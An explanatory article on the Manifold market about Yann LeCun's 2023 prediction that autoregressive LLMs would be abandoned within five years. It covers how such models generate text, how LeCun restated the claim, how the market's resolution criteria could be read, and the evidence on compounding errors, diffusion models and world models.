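# The Manifold market on Yann LeCun's prediction that autoregressive language models would be abandoned within five years

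## What LeCun predicted and how a Manifold market works

In May 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said that within five years no one in their right mind would use autoregressive large language models (LLMs), the type of program behind ChatGPT. His remark is the basis for the question "Will anyone in their right mind still use autoregressive LLMs in 2028?" on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. YES means that people do still use such models and LeCun was wrong.

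LeCun has since restated the prediction many times, rarely in the same words. Some later versions are much easier to defend than the first.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive LLM writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) writes that such a model "Outputs one text token after another".

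Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: say 50% for "boiling", 20% for "on", and small amounts for everything else (these numbers are invented). The program then draws one token according to those probabilities. If it draws "on", the text becomes "The kettle is on", and all of that goes back into the model as the input for the next step. Now "the" gets 70%. After that "stove" gets 60%, and a full stop 90%. The chance of this particular ending is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 7.6%. For a text of n tokens the general rule is

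P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The equation is true of any probability distribution over texts. What makes a model autoregressive is that it uses the equation as a recipe, computing the factors from left to right and committing to a token at each step. Nothing in the loop ever erases "on". If "on" was a bad choice, the model can only write its way out by adding more, and LeCun's argument that errors accumulate starts from there.

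Most LLMs are both autoregressive and transformers, and people often conflate the two terms, but they describe different properties. "Autoregressive" describes the order in which a model generates text, while a transformer is a design for the network that computes the probabilities. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives examples that show the difference. In Jamba, a model from the company AI21, only one layer in eight uses attention, the transformer's characteristic operation, and the others use a design called Mamba. Jamba is still autoregressive because it writes one token after another. LLaDA is a diffusion language model that uses a transformer to fill in masked text, many tokens at once, over several passes. If the whole industry switched to models like LLaDA, it would have abandoned autoregressive LLMs but kept transformers. A switch to models like Jamba would not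 abandon autoregressive LLMs.

### The talk at Northeastern University

LeCun made the prediction in Boston, in a lecture called "From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence". Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?* reports that he spoke on a Wednesday to students, faculty and staff, and that local chief executives and venture capitalists also attended. The recording, Northeastern University's *Yann LeCun, Chief AI Scientist at Meta AI* (2023), went online on Thursday 25 May, which puts the talk on 24 May.

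The wording comes from a listener's notes on the site bitdribble: "5 years from now, no one in their right mind will use them". "Them" refers to autoregressive LLMs, which, according to the next line, better things will replace. The notes are not a transcript, but LeCun used almost the same phrase at Davos two years later, which is a good reason to trust the quotation. Counted from the day of the talk, the deadline is May 2028. The notes also include a prediction that ChatGPT will fade into obscurity within five years. That is a weaker claim, because people could still have good reasons to use an obscure product.

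LeCun had in mind a successor that he calls a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. The notes describe how a machine would use one.

1. A perception module turns what the machine observes into an estimate of the current state of the world.
2. The world model takes that state and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. It repeats this for a whole sequence of imagined actions.
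3. A cost function scores the predicted states, for instance by their distance from a goal.
4. The machine searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, and only then acts.

Control engineers have long done this with models they write by hand. LeCun wants the machine to learn the model by watching video and seeing what its own actions do. He also wants it to plan in layers. His example was a trip to New York, which no one can plan as a list of muscle movements, millisecond by millisecond. A person plans to catch a train, then works out how to get to the station, then how to leave the building. LeCun told the audience that no AI system could learn to plan this way.

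LeCun proposed training the world model with a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next and leaves out the details that no one could predict. If a camera pans across a lecture hall, for example, a good summary can include people sitting in the seats but not their hairstyles.

The successor could be less ambitious, though. LeCun wrote, in posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that a solution would have to make LLMs "non auto-regressive while preserving their fluency". A good enough diffusion language model would do that without a world model. The bitdribble notes suggest that a planner on top of an LLM, or a chain of thought (intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer), could also solve the problem. If LeCun meant that, it is hard to reconcile with his prediction, because an LLM normally writes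 its chain of thought one token at a time.

In the conversation after the lecture, LeCun described LLMs in a way that seems inconsistent with his prediction that they would be abandoned within five years. He asked the audience to think of them "in the long run" as Wikipedia plus newspapers plus the scientific literature, all in a form that people can talk to, which sounds like something people would use. Usama Fayyad, his host, made a prediction that has proved more accurate than LeCun's famous one. He told the university's reporter that some researchers might find these tools boring in five years, but that the tools would matter a great deal economically.

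### The later versions

Two months later, in slides dated July 2023, LeCun (2023) wrote that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed", but did not say when. He wrote that they help with writing text and code. His list of things they were not good for included reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as search engines and calculators.

By March 2024 LeCun sounded milder. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, transcribed on HackerNoon, he called autoregressive LLMs "certainly useful" and said that people could build a whole ecosystem of applications around them, but that they lacked essential components of human-level intelligence. He gave no deadline in that passage either.

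LeCun repeated the five-year timeframe at Davos in January 2025, when an audience member asked whether anyone could predict where AI would be in five years. In the transcript of the session, the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he gives the current paradigm a shelf life of "probably three to five years" and says that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". The transcriber garbled the next few words, but it is clear enough that they limit the claim to LLMs used as the central component of an AI system. This prediction moves the deadline to January 2030 and covers LLMs in general, not only autoregressive ones. A switch to diffusion language models would therefore fulfil the 2023 prediction but count much less towards the 2025 one.

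Later in the same Davos session, LeCun made the prediction without the qualification. Answering a question about models that feign agreement with their training, he said that LLMs are "not going to be with us five years from now". He also said his timetable for the successor depended on his own research plan working out. Quotes from the session can therefore support either a cautious or a bold version of his prediction.

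In September 2025, LeCun again said that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", this time at a New York University seminar, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He then left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs to build world models. In April 2026, he opened a lecture at Brown University with "AI sucks" and said that LLMs were not the future of AI, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*.

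The dates LeCun gave in 2026 are for different events. Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* summarises a podcast from that May in which he expected the industry to recognise the change of paradigm by early 2027. He also promised demonstrations of world models in robotics, industrial control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months. Both fall far short of the industry abandoning autoregressive models, the demonstrations even more so. In another interview that year, he said a consumer version was three to five years away. That would be 2029 at the earliest, after his original prediction expires.

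Meanwhile, LeCun stopped disputing that LLMs are worth using. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as saying "Yes" to whether today's models are useful and have a market. He said they absolutely do not lead to human-level intelligence. He told another audience in 2026 that he uses LLMs himself. His harshest phrase of the year, "completely useless", was about using LLMs on signals such as video and industrial sensor data. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports the phrase from a July conference, where he also granted that LLMs write code.

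LeCun made his clearest concessions in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) also reports him saying that, apart from mathematics and software development, today's AI replays knowledge that humanity had already built up. He added that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots fail at chores that a ten-year-old manages without training, according to the financial site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

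LeCun's concession on code repeats one he made in 2023, but his concession on mathematics is new. Three years before making it, he listed mathematics among the things LLMs were bad at.

LeCun's claim has narrowed considerably. In 2023 he predicted that no sensible person would be using autoregressive models by May 2028. At Davos, in his more careful wording, he predicted that they would no longer be central to AI systems by January 2030. In 2026 he was mostly making a claim about which technology leads to human-level intelligence and useful robots, and a product could lead to neither and still have a billion users. His underlying criticism has hardly changed. In Boston he said that "text is easy" compared with driving a car, and he was still making that comparison in Seoul.

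### Why LeCun thinks LLMs will lose their place

Language comes in discrete units, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next token. With video and sensor readings, the number of plausible next frames is effectively infinite, and no one knows how to write down a probability for each. LeCun therefore argues that LLMs work for tasks that mostly involve manipulating symbols, such as mathematics and code, but break down when a system has to predict how its actions will affect the physical world. Nam (2026) likewise reports in the Korea Times article *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

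At Davos, LeCun also compared the data used to train a large model with the data a young child takes in through sight. A large model trains on 20 or 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes and would take a person several hundred thousand years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, so a small child has taken in as much raw data through vision alone as the largest language models have in training.

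The comparison slightly overstates how much information the child gets, because each second of vision mostly repeats the one before. Even without that problem, it would show only that text alone is a limited source of information. For people to stop using autoregressive LLMs, world models would have to work and arrive within the five years, and something non-autoregressive would also have to take over writing and programming, where LeCun now agrees that LLMs do well. The 2023 prediction depends on LLMs being replaced in those uses, but he talks much less about that than about robots.

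### How Manifold works

Anyone with a Manifold account can write a question and its resolution criteria, which are the rules for whether the market pays YES, NO or nothing. People trade in mana, a play money with the symbol Ṁ, and new users start with Ṁ1,000. On a yes-or-no question, a YES share pays Ṁ1 if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO. A YES share that costs Ṁ0.39 therefore implies a 39% chance, which is how the site displays it. A trader who believes the chance is 60% buys because they expect to gain Ṁ0.21 per share, and this pushes the price up.

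The person who creates a Manifold question normally decides its answer, though the company manages and resolves some, such as *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?*. The result depends heavily on how carefully the creator wrote the rules. For *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, the creator stated in advance that a diffusion LLM could count as a departure from the autoregressive transformer. In *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, traders had to ask whether Mamba or an autoregressive diffusion model counted as a transformer.

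The LeCun market takes its title from the 2023 version of the prediction. The title includes "autoregressive" and "right mind" but does not mention central components. Searches did not find the market's page, so its author's name, rules and price are unknown.

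## Deciding what would count as YES or NO

Without the creator's rules, a trader can rely only on the title, "Will anyone in their right mind still use autoregressive LLMs in 2028?" The ambiguities below come from that wording, and traders on the page may or may not have argued about them.

The most similar question that searches found is one on Manifold about whether a state-of-the-art LLM not based on "next raw token prediction" will exist before 2029. It doesn't help much, because one excellent diffusion language model would resolve it YES even if everyone else kept using autoregressive LLMs, so both questions could easily resolve YES.

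### The title, phrase by phrase

The word "anyone" makes the question very hard for LeCun to win, because one user is enough for YES, however many people have moved on to something else. LeCun's own phrase, "no one", is just as absolute, so the creator's wording is not unfair to him. However, people also use "no one" loosely to mean very few people, as when they say that no one uses fax machines.

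The phrase "in their right mind" could save LeCun's prediction, because it excludes some users. He presumably meant that nobody would have a good reason to choose an autoregressive LLM once something better was available. But suppose that in 2028 a firm has an autoregressive LLM that sorts its customer emails well and costs almost nothing to run, and that a better model would take three months to install. Keeping the old one would be sane. To exclude that firm, the market's creator would have to decide that anyone who uses an outdated model is out of their mind, and then no evidence about users could ever produce a YES.

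"Still use" could refer to several kinds of use. Developers who build products on autoregressive models and laboratories that train new ones have chosen to use them, but people who open a chatbot rarely know how it generates text, so they have not chosen an autoregressive model in any meaningful sense. The word "still" suggests that continued use of older products counts too. If only new projects counted, the answer could become NO while millions of people were using those older products.

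The term "autoregressive LLMs" has a fairly standard technical meaning, which *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), a researcher's essay on the alternatives, also uses. The term describes only how a model generates text. A transformer is still autoregressive if it processes every position of a text in parallel during training, which it can do because the correct earlier tokens are already available. Some Manifold creators instead define LLMs by their training or network design, which changes the answer for several of the borderline cases below.

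The phrase "in 2028" is also ambiguous. LeCun spoke on 24 May 2023, so his five years end on 24 May 2028, but the title covers the whole calendar year. If use at any time in 2028 is enough, the question could resolve YES on 1 January, almost five months before his deadline. If the creator judges by the situation at the end of December, LeCun gets seven extra months. The choice matters only if the industry switches during 2028. That is unlikely, but a question about LeCun's job at Meta ran into trouble over a timing difference of about two days.

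### Two readings

Read literally, the question resolves YES if any sensible person still uses an autoregressive LLM in 2028, which is almost certain. It would resolve NO only if every company replaced the models in its products, researchers stopped running old models for comparison, and hobbyists deleted the copies on their own computers, since nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. LeCun, who said in 2026 that he uses LLMs, would also have to stop.

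On the central-component reading, the question resolves YES only if autoregressive LLMs are still the core of leading AI systems in 2028. That outcome is uncertain, because a handful of developers build the leading systems and could change the core within a product generation or two. Any YES on this reading is also a YES on the literal reading, but the literal reading would still give YES if the leading systems had all switched while banks were still running autoregressive LLMs.

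Readers can only guess which reading the creator would apply. The title favours the literal one, since it does not mention central components. But the literal reading makes the answer obvious, which leaves little reason to ask the question, and LeCun himself limited the claim to central components at Davos. However, he did that in January 2025, when he also moved the deadline to 2030. Combining that qualification with the deadline from his 2023 prediction would test a claim he never made. The literal reading therefore seems more likely for this title, even though the other one would tell people more about AI.

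### Borderline cases

Suppose that by 2028 one of the designs below has replaced everything else, including ordinary chatbots. Would that be enough for a YES?

| Design | Literal reading | Central-component reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought | YES | YES |
| Planner with its own world model, which calls an autoregressive LLM for language | YES | NO |
| Diffusion language model | NO | NO |
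| Model that writes blocks in order and refines each block in parallel | NO, narrowly | NO, narrowly |
| Model that reasons in internal vectors, then writes its answer in tokens | YES | YES, narrowly |
| Non-transformer that writes token by token | YES | YES |

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought the same way it writes its answer, one token after another. Extra training changes which tokens are probable, but the model still generates each token from the ones before it. This is also true when it runs a hundred chains in parallel and the best one is kept.

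The Boston notes give LeCun a possible excuse, because they include a remark that a planner or a chain of thought can solve the problem. The remark may have been LeCun's view or the note-taker's. It appears under a summary of LeCun's criticisms, and the note-taker labels a separate passage at the end as personal opinion, which suggests that the remark came from LeCun. But further down, next to the prediction, the notes describe the problem as "not fixable with current architecture", which suggests the opposite. Even if the remark was LeCun's, it describes a repair to autoregressive LLMs, and the repaired models would still be autoregressive.

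A system that combines an LLM with the kind of planner LeCun wants is harder to judge, because the LLM might only put the planner's results into words. People would still be using an LLM, which is enough for YES on the literal reading, but it would not be the core of the system. In many of today's AI agents, by contrast, an ordinary program repeatedly calls an LLM to decide what to do next. The LLM is the core of those agents, so the answer is YES on both readings.

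One creator tried to settle this sort of case with a numerical threshold. In Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters*, LLMs must account for at least 75% of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) of the most capable general AI system at the end of 2029. A system with a 100-billion-parameter LLM and a 20-billion-parameter planner would pass, since the LLM's share is 83%. If the planner had 40 billion parameters, that share would drop to 71% and the system would fail. Planners without trainable parameters do not count, so adding a hand-written search program to an LLM does not change the LLM's share.

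The rule is precise, but a component's share of the parameters is the wrong measure of whether it is the core of a system. A small world model that chose every action could be the core even if the LLM had 90% of the parameters. The rule is also hard to apply, because companies often keep parameter counts secret. The answer is NO for a leaked system whose count nobody can establish. Even with these definitions, a trader on Manifold called the market "super unclear and ambiguous" and asked what counted as a general AI system, giving YouTube's video recommendations as an example.

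Diffusion language models are easier to classify because they are not autoregressive, even when they are transformers. The creator of the question about frontier architectures seems to have missed this distinction. What looks like an early copy, Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, required a new architecture to be "meaningfully different from a transformer" but counted diffusion LLMs, although some of them, such as LLaDA, are transformers. The copy with more trades uses "an auto-regressive transformer" instead, which removes the contradiction.

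Block models fall between the two types. Suppose a model works in blocks of 32 tokens. It drafts all 32 positions, refines them over several passes, fixes the result and moves on to the next block. The probability of a text with k blocks is then

P(b₁, …, bₖ) = P(b₁) × P(b₂ | b₁) × … × P(bₖ | b₁, …, bₖ₋₁)

which is the rule for an autoregressive LLM with blocks in place of tokens. If each block is one token long, this is an ordinary autoregressive LLM. If a single block covers the whole text, it is a pure diffusion language model. There is no natural place to draw the line.

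The verdict in the table is NO because the usual definition is about single tokens. Block models would be classified the same way in a market on another site, Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027?*, which counts a model as a diffusion LLM if its developers clearly identify "diffusion or iterative denoising" as central to how it generates text. LeCun's complaint that an autoregressive model cannot take back a mistake supports YES, because a block model cannot take one back either once it has finished a block. It finalizes text 32 times in a 1,000-token answer instead of 1,000 times, so the problem is smaller but remains. If the blocks were only two tokens long, it would be unreasonable to say that the industry had abandoned autoregression.

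Speculative decoding can look similar, but it clearly belongs on the YES side because it makes an autoregressive LLM faster without replacing it. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and a large one checks them all in one pass. Guesses are rejected in such a way that the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it token by token.

Reasoning in internal vectors is the case most likely to cause an argument. The description of Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space* gives Coconut, a training method from Meta, as an example. Instead of picking a token as its next input, a Coconut model can feed back a vector, a long list of numbers from inside the network. Each step still depends on the earlier ones, and the model then writes its answer token by token. Writing the answer this way is enough for a YES on the literal reading. The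 central-component verdict is closer, because most of the thinking could be over before the first token appears. It is still YES, since the same network does both the reasoning and the writing sequentially, and the Manifold creator also calls such a model an LLM.

LeCun could reasonably disagree, because he wants machines to reason in abstract representations rather than words. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that LLMs are already a special case of world models and that a continuous path leads from one to the other. If that is right, any dividing line is partly arbitrary, which is a good reason for a creator to draw it before betting starts.

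The last design in the table, a Mamba model that writes token by token, matters mainly to people who use neighbouring markets as evidence. It counts towards YES in the LeCun market, but in the market with the 75% rule it does not count as an LLM, even if its developers trained it to imitate one. If the whole industry switched to Mamba, the market with the 75% rule would resolve NO and the LeCun market should still resolve YES.

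### How other questions about LeCun ended

In October 2023 LeCun wrote that open-source AI models "will soon become unbeatable". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, would decide the Manifold market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* The market would resolve YES only if it was "decisively clear" to him at the end of 2025 that open-source LLMs were more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. The description specified that either open models had to fill the leaderboards, with closed models far behind, or most business spending on running AI had to go to open models. Unclear cases would resolve NO.

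During 2025 a trader argued that R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, already offered the best combination of cost and ability. Another trader replied by quoting the two detailed conditions, which R1 did not meet. The first trader conceded this but complained that the question was "designed to resolve to NO even if the spirit of the question is met". Someone else asked how anyone could measure spending on running models, since the data are not public. The question resolved NO.

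The complaint has some merit, because a model can be the most cost-efficient without winning most of the spending. But LeCun said "unbeatable", which is a strong word, and "no one in their right mind" is at least as strong. Holding him to his exact words led to NO on the open-source question and would lead to YES on the question about 2028, both of which go against him.

The questions about LeCun's departure from Meta should have been easier to decide. He told colleagues in a memo on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). That was so close to the deadline for bets that ended on 31 December that it was hard to tell whether his departure would count.

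Manifold's *Will Yann LeCun remain chief AI scientist at Meta until 2026?* would resolve NO if he left before 1 January 2026 or if someone had "very clearly superseded" him. LeCun's LinkedIn profile listed January 2026 as the end of his job, and a trader reported that a farewell post gave his last day as 2 January. Based on those dates alone, the answer was YES. But in August 2025 his research group had been absorbed by a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which had its own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. In January 2026 the market's creator was leaning towards NO for that reason.

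A trader who had bet on the dates objected that LeCun reported to Alexandr Wang, the head of the division, not Zhao. The trader also asked why the market had stayed open until the new year if a reorganisation months earlier had settled it. That is a good objection, and the creator granted that a NO might have been possible as early as November. People had considered the rules unambiguous when the market opened, but by January the creator wrote of "really kicking myself for not writing better resolution criteria". Searches did not find the final decision.

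The creator of Manifold's *LeCun to leave Meta in 2025* counted only LeCun's actual departure, not an announcement of it. Under the rules, the market would resolve NO if he stayed through the end of 2025, but a clarification said it would resolve YES if he worked on 31 December and was gone the next day. According to a commenter, the betting exchange Kalshi resolved a similar question YES because its rules were about the announcement. The same commenter reported that a user called Bayesian had resolved another Manifold question N/A, which cancels the bets. One trader had noticed in advance that the Kalshi and Manifold rules differed, and held YES on Kalshi and NO on Manifold.

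The phrase "central component" could be hard to judge for the same reason as "very clearly superseded". Both depend on how an organisation or product works internally, which outsiders may not know.

### Criteria for a fair test

Creators of other Manifold questions have already solved parts of the problem. *Is attention all you need?* follows a bet between the AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a transformer-like model will lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Its fixed date and majority requirement are worth copying. In *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, dominance depends on deployed products and adoption by major laboratories as well as on benchmarks, which is closer to what LeCun meant by "use". A question about autonomous AI research has judges, a fixed sample of 20 papers, and descriptions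 of what YES and NO would look like. The approach to avoid is the one in *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, which depends on a single model that the creator picks, so one unusual product could decide the result.

The criteria below test the central-component reading on LeCun's original date. (A literal version would need only one line: YES if any company is paying to run an autoregressive LLM on 24 May 2028.)

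1. The sample is ten general-purpose AI systems open to the public on 24 May 2028. Five are the best systems from the five highest-ranked developers on a leaderboard that the creator names at the start. The other five are the most widely used systems not already in the sample.
2. An LLM is autoregressive if it writes its output one token at a time, whatever its network design. A chain of thought does not change this. Diffusion language models do not count, and nor do models that refine blocks of eight or more tokens in parallel.
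3. An autoregressive LLM is the core of a system if it makes most of the decisions about what the system will write or do. It is not the core if it only puts another component's decisions into words.
4. Three judges with no bets on the question decide by majority, using the developers' documentation. If a developer does not disclose enough, the next system on the same list takes its place.
5. The question resolves YES if autoregressive LLMs are the core of at least five of the ten systems, and NO otherwise. This gives LeCun some leeway, since he said "no one". Nine reasoning models and one diffusion language model would mean YES. Seven planners built on world models would mean NO, even if millions of people were still using old chatbots.

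## Weighing whether autoregressive models are being abandoned

LeCun's prediction rests partly on a piece of arithmetic. Suppose each token has a probability e of sending the answer permanently off course, and that e stays the same whatever the model has written so far. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) is right 0.005% of the time. LLMs that behaved like this would be useless for long programs and proofs. LeCun now grants that LLMs are good at programming and mathematics, so part of the argument must be wrong.

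### Can a model recover from its mistakes?

LeCun himself told Fridman that independent errors were a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out. The assumption that does most of the damage, though, is that errors are permanent. Suppose instead that a model that has gone off course gets back on track with probability r at each step. In the long run it must return as often as it leaves, so if p is the share of time it spends on track, then p × e = (1 − p) × r, which gives

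p = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, p is about 98%. The model still goes wrong roughly ten times in 10,000 tokens, but each lapse lasts 20 tokens on average, and a longer answer is no more likely to end badly. If r were only 0.0001, p would be 9%. So most of the disagreement is about the size of r.

How much an early error matters also depends on the task. A wrong line in a chain of thought does no harm if the model corrects it before answering, but a wrong clause in a contract stays wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a theoretical paper from 2026, finds that quality degrades with length, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable for a contract but not for a chain of thought.

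Sawtell-Rickson gave a small Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. On other attempts it continued the falsehood, so r was above zero, but the self-correction was far from reliable.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 comment on the forum LessWrong in which the writer Gwern made the same objection. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong estimate and then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer, which LeCun's formula does not allow.

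Someone defending LeCun in that exchange had a better argument, which works even if errors are not permanent. An LLM learns by imitating human text, but imperfectly. If each token it writes makes the text 1% less typical of human writing, then after 1,000 tokens the text is only 0.004% as likely as typical human text of that length. The model has drifted into situations its training data hardly cover, and it has no examples of what to do there. Another participant replied that unlikely text can still make sense, which is true but does not explain how the model would learn to handle such situations.

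Reinforcement learning is a more convincing answer. A model attempts a programming or mathematics problem, a program checks the result, and training reinforces what worked. The model therefore learns from its own imperfect attempts as well as from human text. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding.

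### What the tests found

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors build up. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly every model got the first turn right, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

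Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers there were in a model's history, the worse it did at turn 100, and making the model larger did not help. Earlier errors made later ones more likely, so the problem is worse than LeCun's formula implies, because the formula assumes that errors are independent.

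Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. When the researchers asked for many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. DeepSeek-V3, answering without a chain of thought, managed no more than six. The task is artificial and these models are now old, but the large improvement came from writing more tokens, which should have lowered accuracy if LeCun were right.

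LeCun was still describing a real effect. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that small errors build up on arithmetic and other repetitive tasks until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks.

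Developers can also stop errors from accumulating by checking each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a 2025 paper, describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps without a mistake. The system sampled several answers for each step and chose between them by vote. If 1% of samples were wrong and their errors were independent, accepting the first answer to get three votes would cut the error rate per step to about one in 100,000. However, few real jobs divide so neatly into tiny steps.

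Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the formula fails for a different reason, because only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and the rest are easy. If 9% of tokens carry a 0.001 risk of error and the others carry none, a 10,000-token answer is right 41% of the time, compared with 0.005% if every token carried that risk. But a fixed share of risky tokens still produces exponential decay, only more slowly. They avoid this by assuming that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text, but they have not measured this on any benchmark.

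Miranda (2026), at Stanford, proposed a direct test of LeCun's formula in a May post, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. An LLM would write outputs of different lengths, such as proofs, and a strict checker such as the proof-checking program Lean would accept or reject them. Miranda would then see whether the formula or a model with recovery better fitted the success rates. Neither this post nor a June follow-up, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026), reports results. The follow-up calls the formula "a motivation, not a theorem".

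The follow-up offers a good explanation of why LLMs keep improving even if LeCun's assumptions hold. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, a model has an even chance of being right at a length of about 0.7/e tokens, so reducing e from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises that length from about 700 tokens to 7,000. Miranda hypothesizes that the big laboratories have spent enough on data and training to push this length beyond what most users need.

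Errors will also accumulate in LeCun's world-model planner, as Sawtell-Rickson points out, because it too builds each prediction on the last. Planning in a few large steps instead of many small ones should help, but an LLM can do something similar by writing an outline first.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are the most serious competitors to autoregressive models because they do the same job. An autoregressive model runs its network 1,000 times to write 1,000 tokens, while a diffusion model might need only 50 passes (an illustrative figure).

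*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) lists LLaDA and Google's Gemini Diffusion among the examples, but searches found no current performance figures for either. The best documented is Mercury, a series of models from the start-up Inception. The figures below come from *Text Generation by Diffusion* for 2025, The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* for February 2026, and Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* and *Diffusion at Scale* for the autumn.

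| Date | Model | Tokens per second | Quality against other models of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Mercury Coder Small | 737 | Beat GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on at least four of six coding benchmarks; lost to DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite on all six |
| February 2026 | Mercury 2 | 1,009 | Comparable to leading models built for speed |
| September 2026 | Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | Comparable to GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
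| October 2026 | Mercury 3 | 1,068 | As good as or better than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 |

The speeds are not strictly comparable from row to row because the hardware changed. But the Mercury models are much faster than rivals of the same date. Mercury 2 took 1.7 seconds to respond, compared with 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on. Mercury 3 runs four to eight times faster than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

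All of these comparisons are with small, fast models. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, puts Mercury 3 level with the low and middle tiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which leaves their flagships ahead. Companies now have a good reason to choose Mercury for instant replies on a telephone line, but not for very hard programming problems.

The trend supports LeCun's prediction more than the current position does. Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and just as fast, so diffusion models can grow much larger without losing their main advantage, speed. It is unknown whether they can match flagship models on the hardest problems. If they replace autoregressive models, it will probably be because they are fast and cheap, which has little to do with LeCun's argument about errors.

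### Reasoning in internal vectors

When a model picks a token, it discards most of what it had computed about the alternatives. Coconut and similar methods pass a vector to the next step instead, to keep more of that information. Wyatt and colleagues describe this as moving the autoregressive process into a continuous space, so even if it succeeded, it would not clearly support LeCun's prediction.

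An ordinary LLM also begins computing later tokens in advance, although it outputs only one at a time. Wyatt and colleagues report an experiment on GPT-J, an older open model, in which researchers could read two or three future tokens from its internal state.

### World models and AMI Labs

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. By August it had published theoretical papers on JEPA but had not released a model that anyone could download or try. It had also agreed to supply world models to Nabla, a healthcare company, but that deal would not require a public release.

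Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in July that world models complement LLMs rather than replace them. That makes commercial sense, since a hospital or factory could use a world model for predictions and an LLM to talk to staff. But it is a strange position for the head of LeCun's company to take if, as LeCun predicted, nobody in their right mind will be using autoregressive LLMs two years later.

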